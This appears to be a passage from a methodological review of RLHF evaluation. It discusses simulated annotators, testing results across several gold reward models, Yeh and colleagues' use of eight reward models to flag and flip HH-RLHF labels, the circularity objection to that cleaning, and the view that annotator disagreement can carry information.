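Both tests concern labels for a fixed set of items, so passing them doesn't show that a simulated user is suitable for training. They may even favor one that is wrong for training. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer, and such a judge lacks the variability that AlpacaFarm needed to reproduce overoptimization. In the newer study, adding the model made the panel more consistent in 49 of the 71 passes. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant that rejects a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin, which better suits a simulated user that should be as inconsistent as people are.

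### Repeating a study with several gold models

When researchers can't get human labels, they can still test whether a result depends on their choice of gold model. This is worth testing because reward models often disagree. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues had eight high-scoring reward models judge the answer pairs in HH-RLHF. All eight agreed on only 44 percent of the pairs. The published vote counts imply that two of the models chosen at random would disagree on between 14 and 31 percent of all pairs.

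A thorough version would train one generator on each gold model's labels and score every generator with all the gold models. With eight gold models, that takes eight training runs and gives 64 average scores. Eight of those come from a gold model scoring the generator trained on its own labels, and the other 56 show how much of the gain carries over to other gold models. The gold models should come from different developers and different preference data.

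A finding that changes with the gold model needs further evidence before anyone attributes it to people. Even if the finding stays the same, the gold models may share an error, as two judges of the same systems can.

### When reward models judge the human labels

Yeh and colleagues did the reverse, using their eight reward models to test human labels. On 7 percent of the pairs in HH-RLHF, none of the eight models agreed with the human label, and on another 19 percent only one to three did. The researchers conclude that more than a quarter of the dataset is highly unreliable.

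Some of the labels look like plain mistakes. One user asked what Christmas present to buy for a dog, and the original annotator preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed. To check more systematically, the researchers had three annotators relabel 160 pairs. The more reward models had agreed with an original label, the more often these annotators did too. Where all eight models and most of the annotators rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64 percent of the cases to mislabeling. This figure comes from at most 40 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 15 points. The paper later describes the 64 percent as the share of all human mistakes that fall into this group, a different quantity that doesn't follow from its data.

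The researchers then cleaned the dataset automatically by flipping every label that all eight models rejected and removing the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label. GPT-4o compared a Llama 3 model trained on the cleaned data with one trained on the original data, and the first won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons. Another reward model also scored the first model higher, but no people compared the two.

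The objection is that this procedure is circular, because reward models are supposed to predict human preferences, and here their predictions are used to decide which human preferences count. Unanimity among eight models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If each were wrong a quarter of the time, all eight would be wrong about the same pair only once in 65,000 pairs. But if they shared a mistake on just 3 percent of the pairs, about 42 percent of the flipped labels could have been right before the cleaning. A reward model trained on the new labels would learn the mistake as a human preference, and GPT-4o might make the same mistake.

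In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that disagreement is an error in some tasks and information in others. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. But when people judge whether a text is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and there may be no single correct label. Kraus and Kroll also describe a study of violence on television that used detailed rules to get raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

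Yeh and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they kept most of the pairs on which annotators differed in taste. They also suggest having annotators recheck a label when every reward model in the committee rejects it, which avoids the circularity. In HH-RLHF, people would have to judge about 7 percent of the pairs again.
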